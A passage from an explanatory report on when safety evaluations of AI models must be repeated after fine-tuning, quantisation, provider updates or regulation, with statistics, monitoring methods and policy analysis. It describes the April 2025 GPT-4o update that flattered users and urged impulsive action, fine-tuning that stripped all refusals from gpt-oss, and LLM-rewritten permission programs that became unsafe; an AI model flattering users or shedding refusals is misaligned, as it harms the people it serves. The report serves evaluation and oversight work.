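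Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High capability level. In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it performed about as well as o3 on average. In professional-level hacking contests, it scored slightly higher than the released gpt-oss, within the margin of error, but below o3. Every model failed in all five simulated networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to draw out hacking skill, and none added more than four points. They estimate that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts might be practical on a private copy of some software but would probably attract attention on a live system.

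A company that trains a customer-service adapter for gpt-oss-120b, with far less data and computing power than OpenAI used, can use this study to argue that the adapter hasn't created High capability. The study offers no reassurance about refusals, because OpenAI easily removed all of them.

The study's evidence about capabilities is also limited. The researchers used a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss rather than the released version, so even they had to argue for the first premise, that the two had similar capabilities. Their training sets were fairly small and their tools were simple. They didn't try training the model on the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and some had margins of error several points wide.

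Agent software has also improved a great deal since August 2025, and OpenAI's tests don't cover gpt-oss running inside a much better agent program. They don't cover gpt-oss-puzzle-88B either, because OpenAI kept the architecture fixed. The benchmark scores of gpt-oss-puzzle-88B are close to the original's, which makes it unlikely to reach High capability, but that argument is separate from OpenAI's result and needs its own evidence.

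A company with hundreds of customers can do less testing by evaluating a class of adapters in advance. It might define the class as rank-16 adapters that it trains by one fixed procedure on transcripts it has vetted, and then test a random sample. If all 59 adapters in a sample pass, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of adapters from that procedure would fail, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The sample shows how typical adapters behave, but the worst one could still be unsafe. This method suits a company that trains every adapter itself, but not one that accepts adapters from outsiders.

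### Spot checks and the number of prompts

Trying 50 harmful prompts on the new version is worthwhile because it would almost certainly catch a large change, but 50 refusals don't show that nothing has changed. A model that complies with 3% of harmful requests would refuse all 50 about 22% of the time. If the unsafe response rate had risen to 30%, the chance of seeing no failures would be about one in 55 million.

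To support a claim about a low rate, the company needs more prompts. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

If a model passes all n tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is approximately 3/n, or about 1% for 300 tests. A single failure raises the limit considerably. In Reynolds's example, one failure in 200 tests gives an upper limit of 2.35%, and two give 3.11%. The calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests that the claim covers, so thirty rewordings of each of ten requests would be weaker evidence than 300 separate requests.

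Even a perfect score doesn't show that the new version is as safe as the old one. If the old rate was 0.1%, the new rate could be nearly ten times as high and still be under the limit. To detect an increase, the company has to test both versions. Suppose it wants to notice a rise from 1% to 3%, accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The number of prompts for each version is approximately

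n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 600

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 80% chance of detecting a real rise. With 600 prompts per version, the company would expect about six failures from the old version and 18 from the new one. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 1,800 prompts per version.

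To claim that the two versions are equally safe, the company needs to set a margin in advance for the largest difference that counts as equal, as Gringras did for the programs surrounding a model.

### Prompts whose outcome changes

Two versions can have the same failure rate and fail on different prompts. Suppose the company gives both versions the same n prompts. Let b be the number that only the new version fails, and c the number that only the old version fails. The change in the failure rate is (b − c)/n, while the share of prompts whose outcome changes is

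F = (b + c)/n

If the old version failed on 10 of 1,000 prompts and the new version fails on 10 different ones, the failure rate is 1% both times, but F is 2%. The new version answers unsafely on ten prompts where the company had recorded safe answers. If the old failures were fake product reviews and the new ones are instructions for poisoning someone, the model has become much more dangerous even though its failure rate is the same.

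In at least one real dataset, score changes on individual questions often cancel out in the average. Reynolds describes an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared the scores with and without it. Across 32 comparisons, the median change in the average score was 0.68 percentage points, while the median change per question, ignoring direction, was 6.78 points. Most of the changed outcomes also cancelled out in Kaya's test of eight-bit rounding.

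Some changed outcomes are due to chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. The company should therefore test the old version twice to measure F when nothing has changed. A low F doesn't prove that the new version is safe, because F doesn't count prompts on which both versions fail.

Testing both versions of the model on the same prompts makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose that 12 of 600 prompts change from safe to unsafe and two change the other way, so that total failures rise from 6 to 16. If changes in either direction were equally likely, at least 12 of the 14 would be from safe to unsafe only about 0.6% of the time. Comparing only the totals, as if they came from separate sets of prompts, gives about 1.6%, which is weaker evidence of a real rise in failures. The company should keep the result for every prompt, because it can't work out how many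 prompts changed in each direction from two overall failure rates.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a safety evaluation with thousands of prompts will miss a change that none of them measures. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted to make the default personality more intuitive and effective. The model instead became noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

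The update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the model's sycophancy. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

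OpenAI had tested the new version before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user trial had been positive.

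By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning all users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and the user trial over the hands-on testers. The criticism is fair, but the testers' concerns were mostly about tone and style, and a company that blocked every release over a vague impression would release very little. The more basic fault was that OpenAI had no deployment test for a risk it already knew about. OpenAI has since concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It has promised to add the missing test and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the test results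 are good.

### Repeating only some of the tests

Reynolds argues in the July 2026 paper that a company doesn't have to repeat everything after each update, even if no change is safely small. A claim about a product normally depends on a chain of inferences, and the company needs to re-examine only those whose object, conditions or assumptions the update changes. It can often keep its test questions, scoring rules and reference answers, along with its evidence about parts of the system that haven't changed. Claims about what the model writes need new evidence whenever the model changes materially.

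*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots, recommends that engineers work out which claims and tests each safety-relevant change affects. A minor change may need only a few targeted tests, while a change to the robot's body, its core behaviour or the actions it is allowed to take can require a new evaluation of the whole system.

For the customer-service company, the division might look like this:

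| Change | Tests to repeat | What the company can probably keep |
|---|---|---|
| New adapter trained on refund calls | Refusals, advice on ordinary questions, error rate of the filter on answers | Capability results for chemistry and hacking, error rate of the filter on prompts |
| Pruned or lower-precision version | Refusals, accuracy of the judge, thresholds of internal monitors | Findings of low capability, if nobody has retrained the model to recover skills |
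| Web search | Capability in every field the search covers, refusals with the tool available, resistance to hostile text in web pages | Results for customers who don't get the tool |

Partial re-testing is risky because it combines new results with old ones, and the combined figure can be wrong even when each separate figure is correct. Suppose the old model gave unsafe answers to 5% of harmful requests and the output filter caught 90% of them, so that 0.5% reached the user. The company installs a new adapter, tests the model without the filter and finds 5% again. The 0.5% figure may no longer hold, because the model may now write its unsafe answers in a friendly, chatty style that the filter catches only 60% of the time, and then 2% would reach the user. Reynolds gives a similar example in which lawyers reviewing AI-written drafts catch 90% of the faults overall but miss many of the faults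 that the best systems make.

In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue for evaluating the whole deployed system because an answer may depend on retrieved documents, stored memories, a routing decision and a human reviewer as well as the model. They add that an update to the model can silently change previously validated behaviour. Partial re-testing should therefore include at least a short test of the complete system.

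Judging whether an earlier safety result still applies also requires knowing what changed. If a provider won't let customers stay on one version, or won't tell them enough about its updates, Reynolds recommends that customers approve the system only for narrower or conditional uses.

### Revalidation before deployment

In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested what happens when a system uses old results to choose what to deploy (*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, 2026). They studied small programs that control whether an AI agent may carry out an action. Language models repeatedly rewrote these programs to make them more efficient, and each new version had to pass a full set of tests. A typical change was to store a permission decision and reuse it until the version number of the user's access token changed.

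After four rounds, the researchers changed the rules. In one task, permission now also depended on a grant elsewhere in the system, and someone could revoke that grant without changing the token. The original programs checked permission every time and still worked. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe. Those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to block permitted actions instead, and those from Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. Nobody had altered the unsafe programs since they passed their tests, so only the third premise failed.

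The rewriting then continued for six more rounds under four different rules. The table shows how many of the 72 final programs were unsafe.

| Results used to choose the program to edit | Results used to choose the program to deploy | Unsafe on the original tests | Unsafe on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 22 | 23 |
| Current | Old | 22 | 23 |
| Old | Current | 0 | 2 |
| Current | Current | 0 | 0 |

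Checking the program before deployment accounted for nearly all of the difference. In a further experiment with existing search software, 22 of 48 programs stayed unsafe because the software still chose by the old scores. The new tests had exposed the problem, and the system had a correct alternative in storage every time.

A company also needs a rule for what to do when the current version and all its proposed replacements fail. In 14 trials where this happened, going back to the original program restored safety every time, while keeping the current one left the system unsafe. The original worked because the rules hadn't changed. If the rules change, an old version may fail too, so Zhang and colleagues recommend testing the fallback under current conditions and pausing the system if nothing passes. A company that plans to return to its March adapter in an emergency should test that adapter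 with its present tools and prompts.

With full testing from the start, the final optimised programs were all correct and still cost over 43% less to run on average. That saving excludes the cost of the tests, which can be larger than the saving if a program is used only briefly. The experiment also had an exact rule for whether each action was allowed. Refusal testing has no such rule, and a judge model that misreads answers would make revalidation much less reliable.

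Revalidating many versions makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by luck. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing and a company tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reusing the same prompts makes this worse, because engineers gradually fit the model to them. Sun and colleagues address both problems by generating new test data for every update and making the standard stricter each time. The permitted chance of wrongly approving update r is proportional to 1/r². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the total risk stays within a fixed limit however many updates follow.

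Researchers tested this validation on two AI agents that analyse data, with a target false-positive rate of 5%. Without validation, the rate reached 9.8% in one agent and 18.3% in the other. With it, neither agent's rate exceeded 4.5%. The researchers could simulate as much data as they needed and knew the right answer in advance. Safety testers have to write or collect new harmful requests and then judge the replies, so refreshing their tests takes more work. They can still keep some prompts hidden from the engineers, and replace them after using them to reject a version.

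## Whether outsiders can tell which version is being served

A company that uses a model through a provider's API relies on the provider to say when the model changes. If the provider replaces the base model in April, a customer-service company's March report no longer describes the model the company uses, even though nothing in the company's own files has changed. Regulators and researchers who read the provider's published safety results have the same problem.

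To apply a published evaluation to a response, an outsider has to link the snapshot the testers examined to the identifier the service returns, and that identifier to the weights and settings that produced the response. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Abraham and Bucknall point out that the card doesn't match its results to these snapshots. Even if it did, the identifier would still be only the provider's statement about what it ran.

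The problem is greater for open-weight models, because many companies serve them under the same name. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 23 providers offering DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. Each can choose its own numerical precision, software and filters.

### What providers publish

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of 29 questions about how nine model providers disclose changes. They scored seven hosts, companies that serve other developers' models, on four further questions. These are some of the results for the nine providers:

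| What the provider publishes or offers | Providers |
|---|---|
| Identifiers that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented way to fix requests to one snapshot | 5 |
| A list showing which snapshot each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to verify the link from a response to its evaluation | 0 |

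Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 only partly ties its results to the released version. It states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards.

DeepSeek's identifier "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases over nineteen months. Customers could follow the changes only by reading the release notes.

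Among the hosts, only Together AI disclosed each model's numerical precision. It served gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq served the same model without stating its precision. Precision can affect refusals, so a customer choosing between the two hosts is missing information that could matter for safety.

Replicate, another host, identifies each version by a content hash and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash and later request the same version. This is the strongest identifier Abraham and Bucknall found, although the customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

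One person assigned all the scores, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported them but didn't score the providers independently. For every question on which all the providers scored zero, the researchers also searched for counterexamples, which makes the zero in the table more credible. That zero means outsiders had no public way to verify the link, though providers may still keep good internal records.

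### Comparing answers from outside

Without such a link, outsiders can test whether a service behaves like a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to both and compare the two collections of answers. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, uses a function k that scores how similar two answers are:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

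Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, and y and y′ are answers from the service. Suppose answers from the same source have an average similarity of 0.80. If answers from different sources are equally similar, the result is 0.80 + 0.80 − 1.60 = 0. If their similarity is only 0.70, the result is 0.20. The tester can then shuffle the answers between the two groups many times to see how often a result that large occurs by chance.

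Gao and colleagues' test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the changes they tried, using about ten samples per prompt. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services offering four Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, compared six third-party services hosting a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own service. All six differed significantly from DeepSeek's service on the 12 prompts used, while a second sample from DeepSeek's service matched the first. Outsiders usually have no trusted copy of a closed model, so they can only compare the service with its own earlier answers.

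### Tracking the probabilities of a single token

Comparing whole answers every hour is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, instead send the prompt "x" and request one token. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the server processes each request alongside different ones. The researchers therefore average them over several requests and compute

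S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods, and n is the number of tokens compared. If one token's average moves from −0.20 to −0.35 and another's from −2.10 to −1.80, S is (0.15 + 0.30)/2 = 0.225. At GPT-4.1 prices, an hourly test costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for a version of the whole-answer test.

In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. LoRA adapters were harder to detect with every method the researchers tried. After 16 training steps on a small Qwen model, LoRA had moved the weights less than a thousandth as far as full fine-tuning. These adapters were trained very lightly, with one example per step, so an adapter trained on thousands of call transcripts would probably be easier to detect. The result still matters because even small weight changes can weaken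 refusals.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each a model as offered by one provider) at ten providers for more than four months. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would give about 438 false alarms per endpoint each year, so they reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but the rates also differed. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years of monitoring, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year. Publishing a model's weights therefore doesn't ensure that companies serve it unchanged.

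No provider confirmed any of the changes. When the researchers asked about earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method for the rest, which looks for prompts where the two highest-scoring tokens have almost the same score. A model chooses each token with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the token's score and T is the sampling temperature. Two tokens with equal scores each appear half the time. If a small change to the model raises one score by 0.05, that token's share rises to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at 0.01. Outsiders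 can therefore use a few words of output to detect a change too small to affect most answers.

### An audit repeated after a year

A fixed identifier should make an old evaluation easier to rely on. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested this by running the same fairness audit on "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", a dated OpenAI snapshot, in September 2025 and again in September 2026. The model acted as an investor and decided how much to give start-up founders who differed only in name and university. Each audit used 5,400 requests, and the prompts were byte-for-byte identical between the two audits.

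The advantage of having attended an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the advantage of a French name over a White American one disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured differed significantly between the two years (p = 0.005). A third run five weeks later gave results close to the second, so ordinary variation between runs is a less likely explanation for the change.

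The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. No single effect changed significantly under the strictest test, and the 2025 records don't include the model name the service returned. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at OpenAI's endpoints in 2025, but their monitoring ended about nine months before the second audit, and their threshold would have missed small changes. Facchini's paper is a single-author preprint, and it is about fairness, so it doesn't show that refusals or dangerous capabilities changed.

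By September 2026, providers had retired two of the other three models in the 2025 audit, and the host had withdrawn the third from the service that Facchini used. Identifiers can also outlast the models they refer to. From 8 October 2026, Google redirected requests for "gemini-3.7-flash" to "gemini-3.8-flash". It announced this in its changelog, but a customer who looked only at the responses wouldn't have known.

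### What detection leaves unanswered

A detected change shows only that the service's output is different. If the log probabilities shift, the provider may have replaced an adapter, lowered the precision, altered the attention mechanism, edited the system prompt or moved the model to different chips. Chauvin and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish between these causes. In one of their 37 cases, the returned tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converted numbers into text.

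The size of a difference in answers doesn't show whether the model has become less safe. Wu and colleagues found little association between how far a service's answers differed from DeepSeek's and how well it answered difficult science questions, but they didn't measure refusals. A tester who detects a change has to repeat the safety tests to learn whether safety has worsened.

Finding no difference is weak evidence too. On 1 July 2026, according to documents that Facchini examined, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. A filter that responds only to dangerous requests wouldn't affect the answer to the prompt "x", so single-token monitoring would probably miss such a change. A dishonest provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and send them to the advertised model, while serving everyone else a cheaper one.

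Providers can obstruct outside testing without intending to hide anything. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there. Contracts may be a larger obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had terms that restricted benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it. They recommend legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

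### Version records and hashes

A fixed identifier would be more useful if it covered the whole deployed configuration. Anthropic promises that its fixed model versions won't change, but Facchini notes that the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. Facchini proposes that every response include the identifier the customer requested, the model that answered and a fingerprint of the system. The customer-service company could store these details with its test results and repeat the tests when any of them changed.

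The provider could build the fingerprint from hashes. Let H be a hash function, and let the provider compute

fingerprint = H(H(base weights), H(adapter), H(architecture and precision), H(system prompt), H(filters))

Changing the adapter would change the fingerprint even if the base weights stayed the same. If the provider also published the five inner hashes, customers could see which part had changed. The hashes wouldn't reveal the weights, so most trade secrets would stay protected. But anyone could work out the precision by hashing the few likely settings and comparing the results with the published hash. To keep such a setting secret, the provider would have to add a random value to it before hashing.

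Many providers will want to keep some of these details secret, because precision and routing can reveal how a company cuts costs, and a detailed account of a new filter could help people get around it. Publishing precision is at least practical, since Together AI has done it.

### Proof that the provider ran the stated model

A hash identifies a file but doesn't prove that the provider used it for a particular response. *NanoZK* (2026) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the secret information behind it. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights and later proves that an answer came from them. The proof would also expose a silent reduction in precision, but it doesn't necessarily cover a filter outside the model. Generating a proof can also take a lot of computation. Chauvin and colleagues cite an earlier system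 that took several minutes to generate one for a model with 13 billion weights.

Other schemes rely on a trusted auditor. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), the auditor registers the claimed models once and then checks public responses without access to the provider's systems.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) keeps the weights and architecture hidden from the auditor and adds little computation, but assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. If every check were perfect, checking 29 randomly chosen requests would catch such a provider about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95. If the provider cheated on only one request in a thousand, the same number of checks would miss it about 97% of the time.

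### The cost of keeping versions fixed

Customers who stay on an unchanging version also keep its faults. If someone discovers a jailbreak, the provider can either repair that version in place, which breaks the promise that it won't change, or release a repaired version under a new identifier and wait for customers to switch. Keeping old versions available also takes memory and staff time.

Requiring a full evaluation before every change would delay urgent repairs, such as OpenAI's emergency edit to GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025. Giving the edited version a new identifier would have recorded the change without delaying it. Abraham and Bucknall's proposed rules would similarly let a provider change a prompt or filter first and log the change within a fixed period. Until someone tested the repaired version, customers would know that it had changed but not whether the repair had worked.

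## Company policies and laws on testing a modified model

When the customer-service company replaces its adapter, it can mostly decide for itself which tests to repeat. The developer of the base model is subject to its own published policy and, if the model is large enough, to laws in the European Union, California and, from January 2027, New York. Most of these rules depend on whether a change makes the model more capable or takes a lot of computing power, and few depend on whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

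### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each area has a High threshold and a more serious Critical one.

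The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. This report sets out the protections for a deployment and how well they work, and a separate Capabilities Report gives the test results. OpenAI lists four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
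- any agent system, including a significant internal one, that substantially extends what AI can do
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if the old reports are "no longer reasonably applicable"
- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability

The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases. Every covered model goes through automated capability tests before deployment, and the group can then ask for a deeper investigation, such as testing by outside experts or a laboratory study.

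A footnote exempts many modified models from additional safety measures. If OpenAI has found that a model is below the High threshold, versions that it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from that model ordinarily need none, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

This is sensible for the dangers the framework covers, since rounding a model's weights doesn't give it new knowledge of subjects such as chemistry. But the footnote doesn't account for a loss of refusals, which Kadadekar found in ten quantised models whose answers were otherwise about as good as before. OpenAI could fairly reply that a model below High can't give much help with a severe harm even if it never refuses. That argument doesn't apply to fraud or harassment, which the framework leaves to other policies.

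The footnote also applies to fewer models than it did in 2025. OpenAI has since classified all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and cybersecurity, so the footnote doesn't cover models fine-tuned from them. Refusals matter more above the High threshold, because OpenAI can argue in a Safeguards Report that malicious users won't get dangerous help from a model that refuses and resists jailbreaks. If fine-tuning weakens those refusals, the report may no longer address the risk, and the framework would then require a new assessment. The same loss of refusals might require no action in a model below the threshold.

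OpenAI's list includes allowing customers to fine-tune a model but not each customer's adapter, so OpenAI has to assess the fine-tuning service as a whole, which is practical if thousands of customers use it. OpenAI also treats any single capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do and watches for better tools and prompting methods, so it may need to retest a model that hasn't changed.

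Evaluators may disagree about whether a modification has significantly increased capability. According to thezvi's account of the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI's High-level biology tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, and its Critical-level tests showed a small gain. An outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. In cybersecurity, thezvi read the tests as showing a moderate gain overall, but the outside firm Irregular found none. GPT-6.2 was a major release, so OpenAI had to test it anyway. With a minor update, whether the framework applied could depend on how such a disagreement was resolved.

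### The version now in force

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* attributes the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In the April 2025 text, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached those thresholds. But *Path to Astra*, in which OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, still linked to the 2025 version.

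The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework still seems to be in force. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include no new framework, and the GPT-6.2 system card still applies the High and Critical thresholds.

OpenAI's practice now goes beyond that text. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes three stages: research in sealed-off environments, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. At each stage, the company considers whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and what it can access. A model that gains access to more systems could therefore fail a review even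 if its weights hadn't changed.

### OpenAI's report updates and lighter tests

OpenAI (2026) published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how it complies with new laws. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, but the new policy covers smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks.

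For a model subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". OpenAI's examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or connections to OpenAI's systems that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI completes a risk assessment before it updates the report.

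OpenAI decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under an EU code.

Between full assessments, OpenAI may run lighter tests to find out whether it needs more safeguards or a new report, for example, when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. These tests would suit a small update, but OpenAI says only that it may run them "from time to time", so outsiders can't count on them after every change.

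OpenAI publishes more about updates than these triggers require. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, another for Luna dated 29 October, and an addendum to Astra's system card for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. The documents for the first update and for Terra report many behaviour evaluations.

The two documents report different tests. OpenAI's October update has a separate section on jailbreaks spread over several messages. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no such section between those on jailbreaks and prompt injection, but it includes a test of whether Terra would exploit a planted target while working on difficult hacking problems. Customers who want to compare a particular result across updates may not find it in both.

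### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had numerical triggers for a full assessment. Under the 2025 versions, Anthropic compared each new model with the last one it had fully assessed. It carried out another full assessment if the new model's test results corresponded to at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods), or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. The six-month rule was a good way to account for many small gains adding up.

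Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that considers its models and safeguards together, and it assesses significantly more capable models when it releases them. Regular reports also catch gradual changes, but a modest update made just after one report could be in use for months before the next.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. This rule would probably require an assessment for a new tool that let the model do something dangerous, but not for an adapter that halved the model's refusals without changing its abilities.

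### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the company that developed the model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks.

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as an indicator. A company is presumed to be the provider of the modified model if its modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original.

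When the company does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes one third of 10²⁵ operations if the original poses systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ if it is another general-purpose model.

The Commission counts everything the original provider does to a model after the main pre-training run starts, before or after release, as part of the same model's life cycle, so the provider's duties continue through every update. By this reasoning, DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp would probably be the same model as V3.1-Terminus, despite its new attention mechanism. If another company had done the same work, the one-third rule would determine whether that company became a provider.

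### The arithmetic for an adapter

Engineers usually estimate training compute with the formula

C = 6PD

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, a weight takes part in about two operations on the way forward through the network and four on the way back, when training works out the corrections.

Suppose the customer-service company trains an adapter for a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens, or about 50,000 call transcripts of 2,000 tokens each:

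C = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

This figure is slightly too high for an adapter. The base weights don't change, so training can skip calculating corrections to them, which cuts the computation by about a third, to roughly 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

One third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly 80,000 times the higher figure for the adapter. Eight H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could train the adapter in under four hours, but would need about 33 years to reach the threshold. If the base model didn't pose systemic risk and the company couldn't estimate the compute used to train it, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²², about 800 times what the adapter needs.

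If the company knows how the original was trained, the comparison is even simpler. The number of weights is the same on both sides and cancels out:

6PD(new) / 6PD(original) = D(new) / D(original)

The company crosses the threshold only if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is five trillion, which is 50,000 times as many as the adapter was trained on.

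Even extensive architecture changes can stay below the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3, the ancestor of V3.1-Terminus, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the conversion to sparse attention used 946 billion, about 6% of that. NVIDIA distilled its pruned version of gpt-oss-120B on 84 billion tokens. That training would have taken about 4.4 × 10²² operations even if every token had used all 88 billion remaining weights, and a mixture of experts uses only some of them for each token. This is about 75 times less than one third of 10²⁵, although generating the training answers and the later reinforcement learning would add to it.

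A web browser or a longer system prompt involves no training at all, so its compute under this rule is zero.

### The EU Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can follow the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a report on every such model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable.

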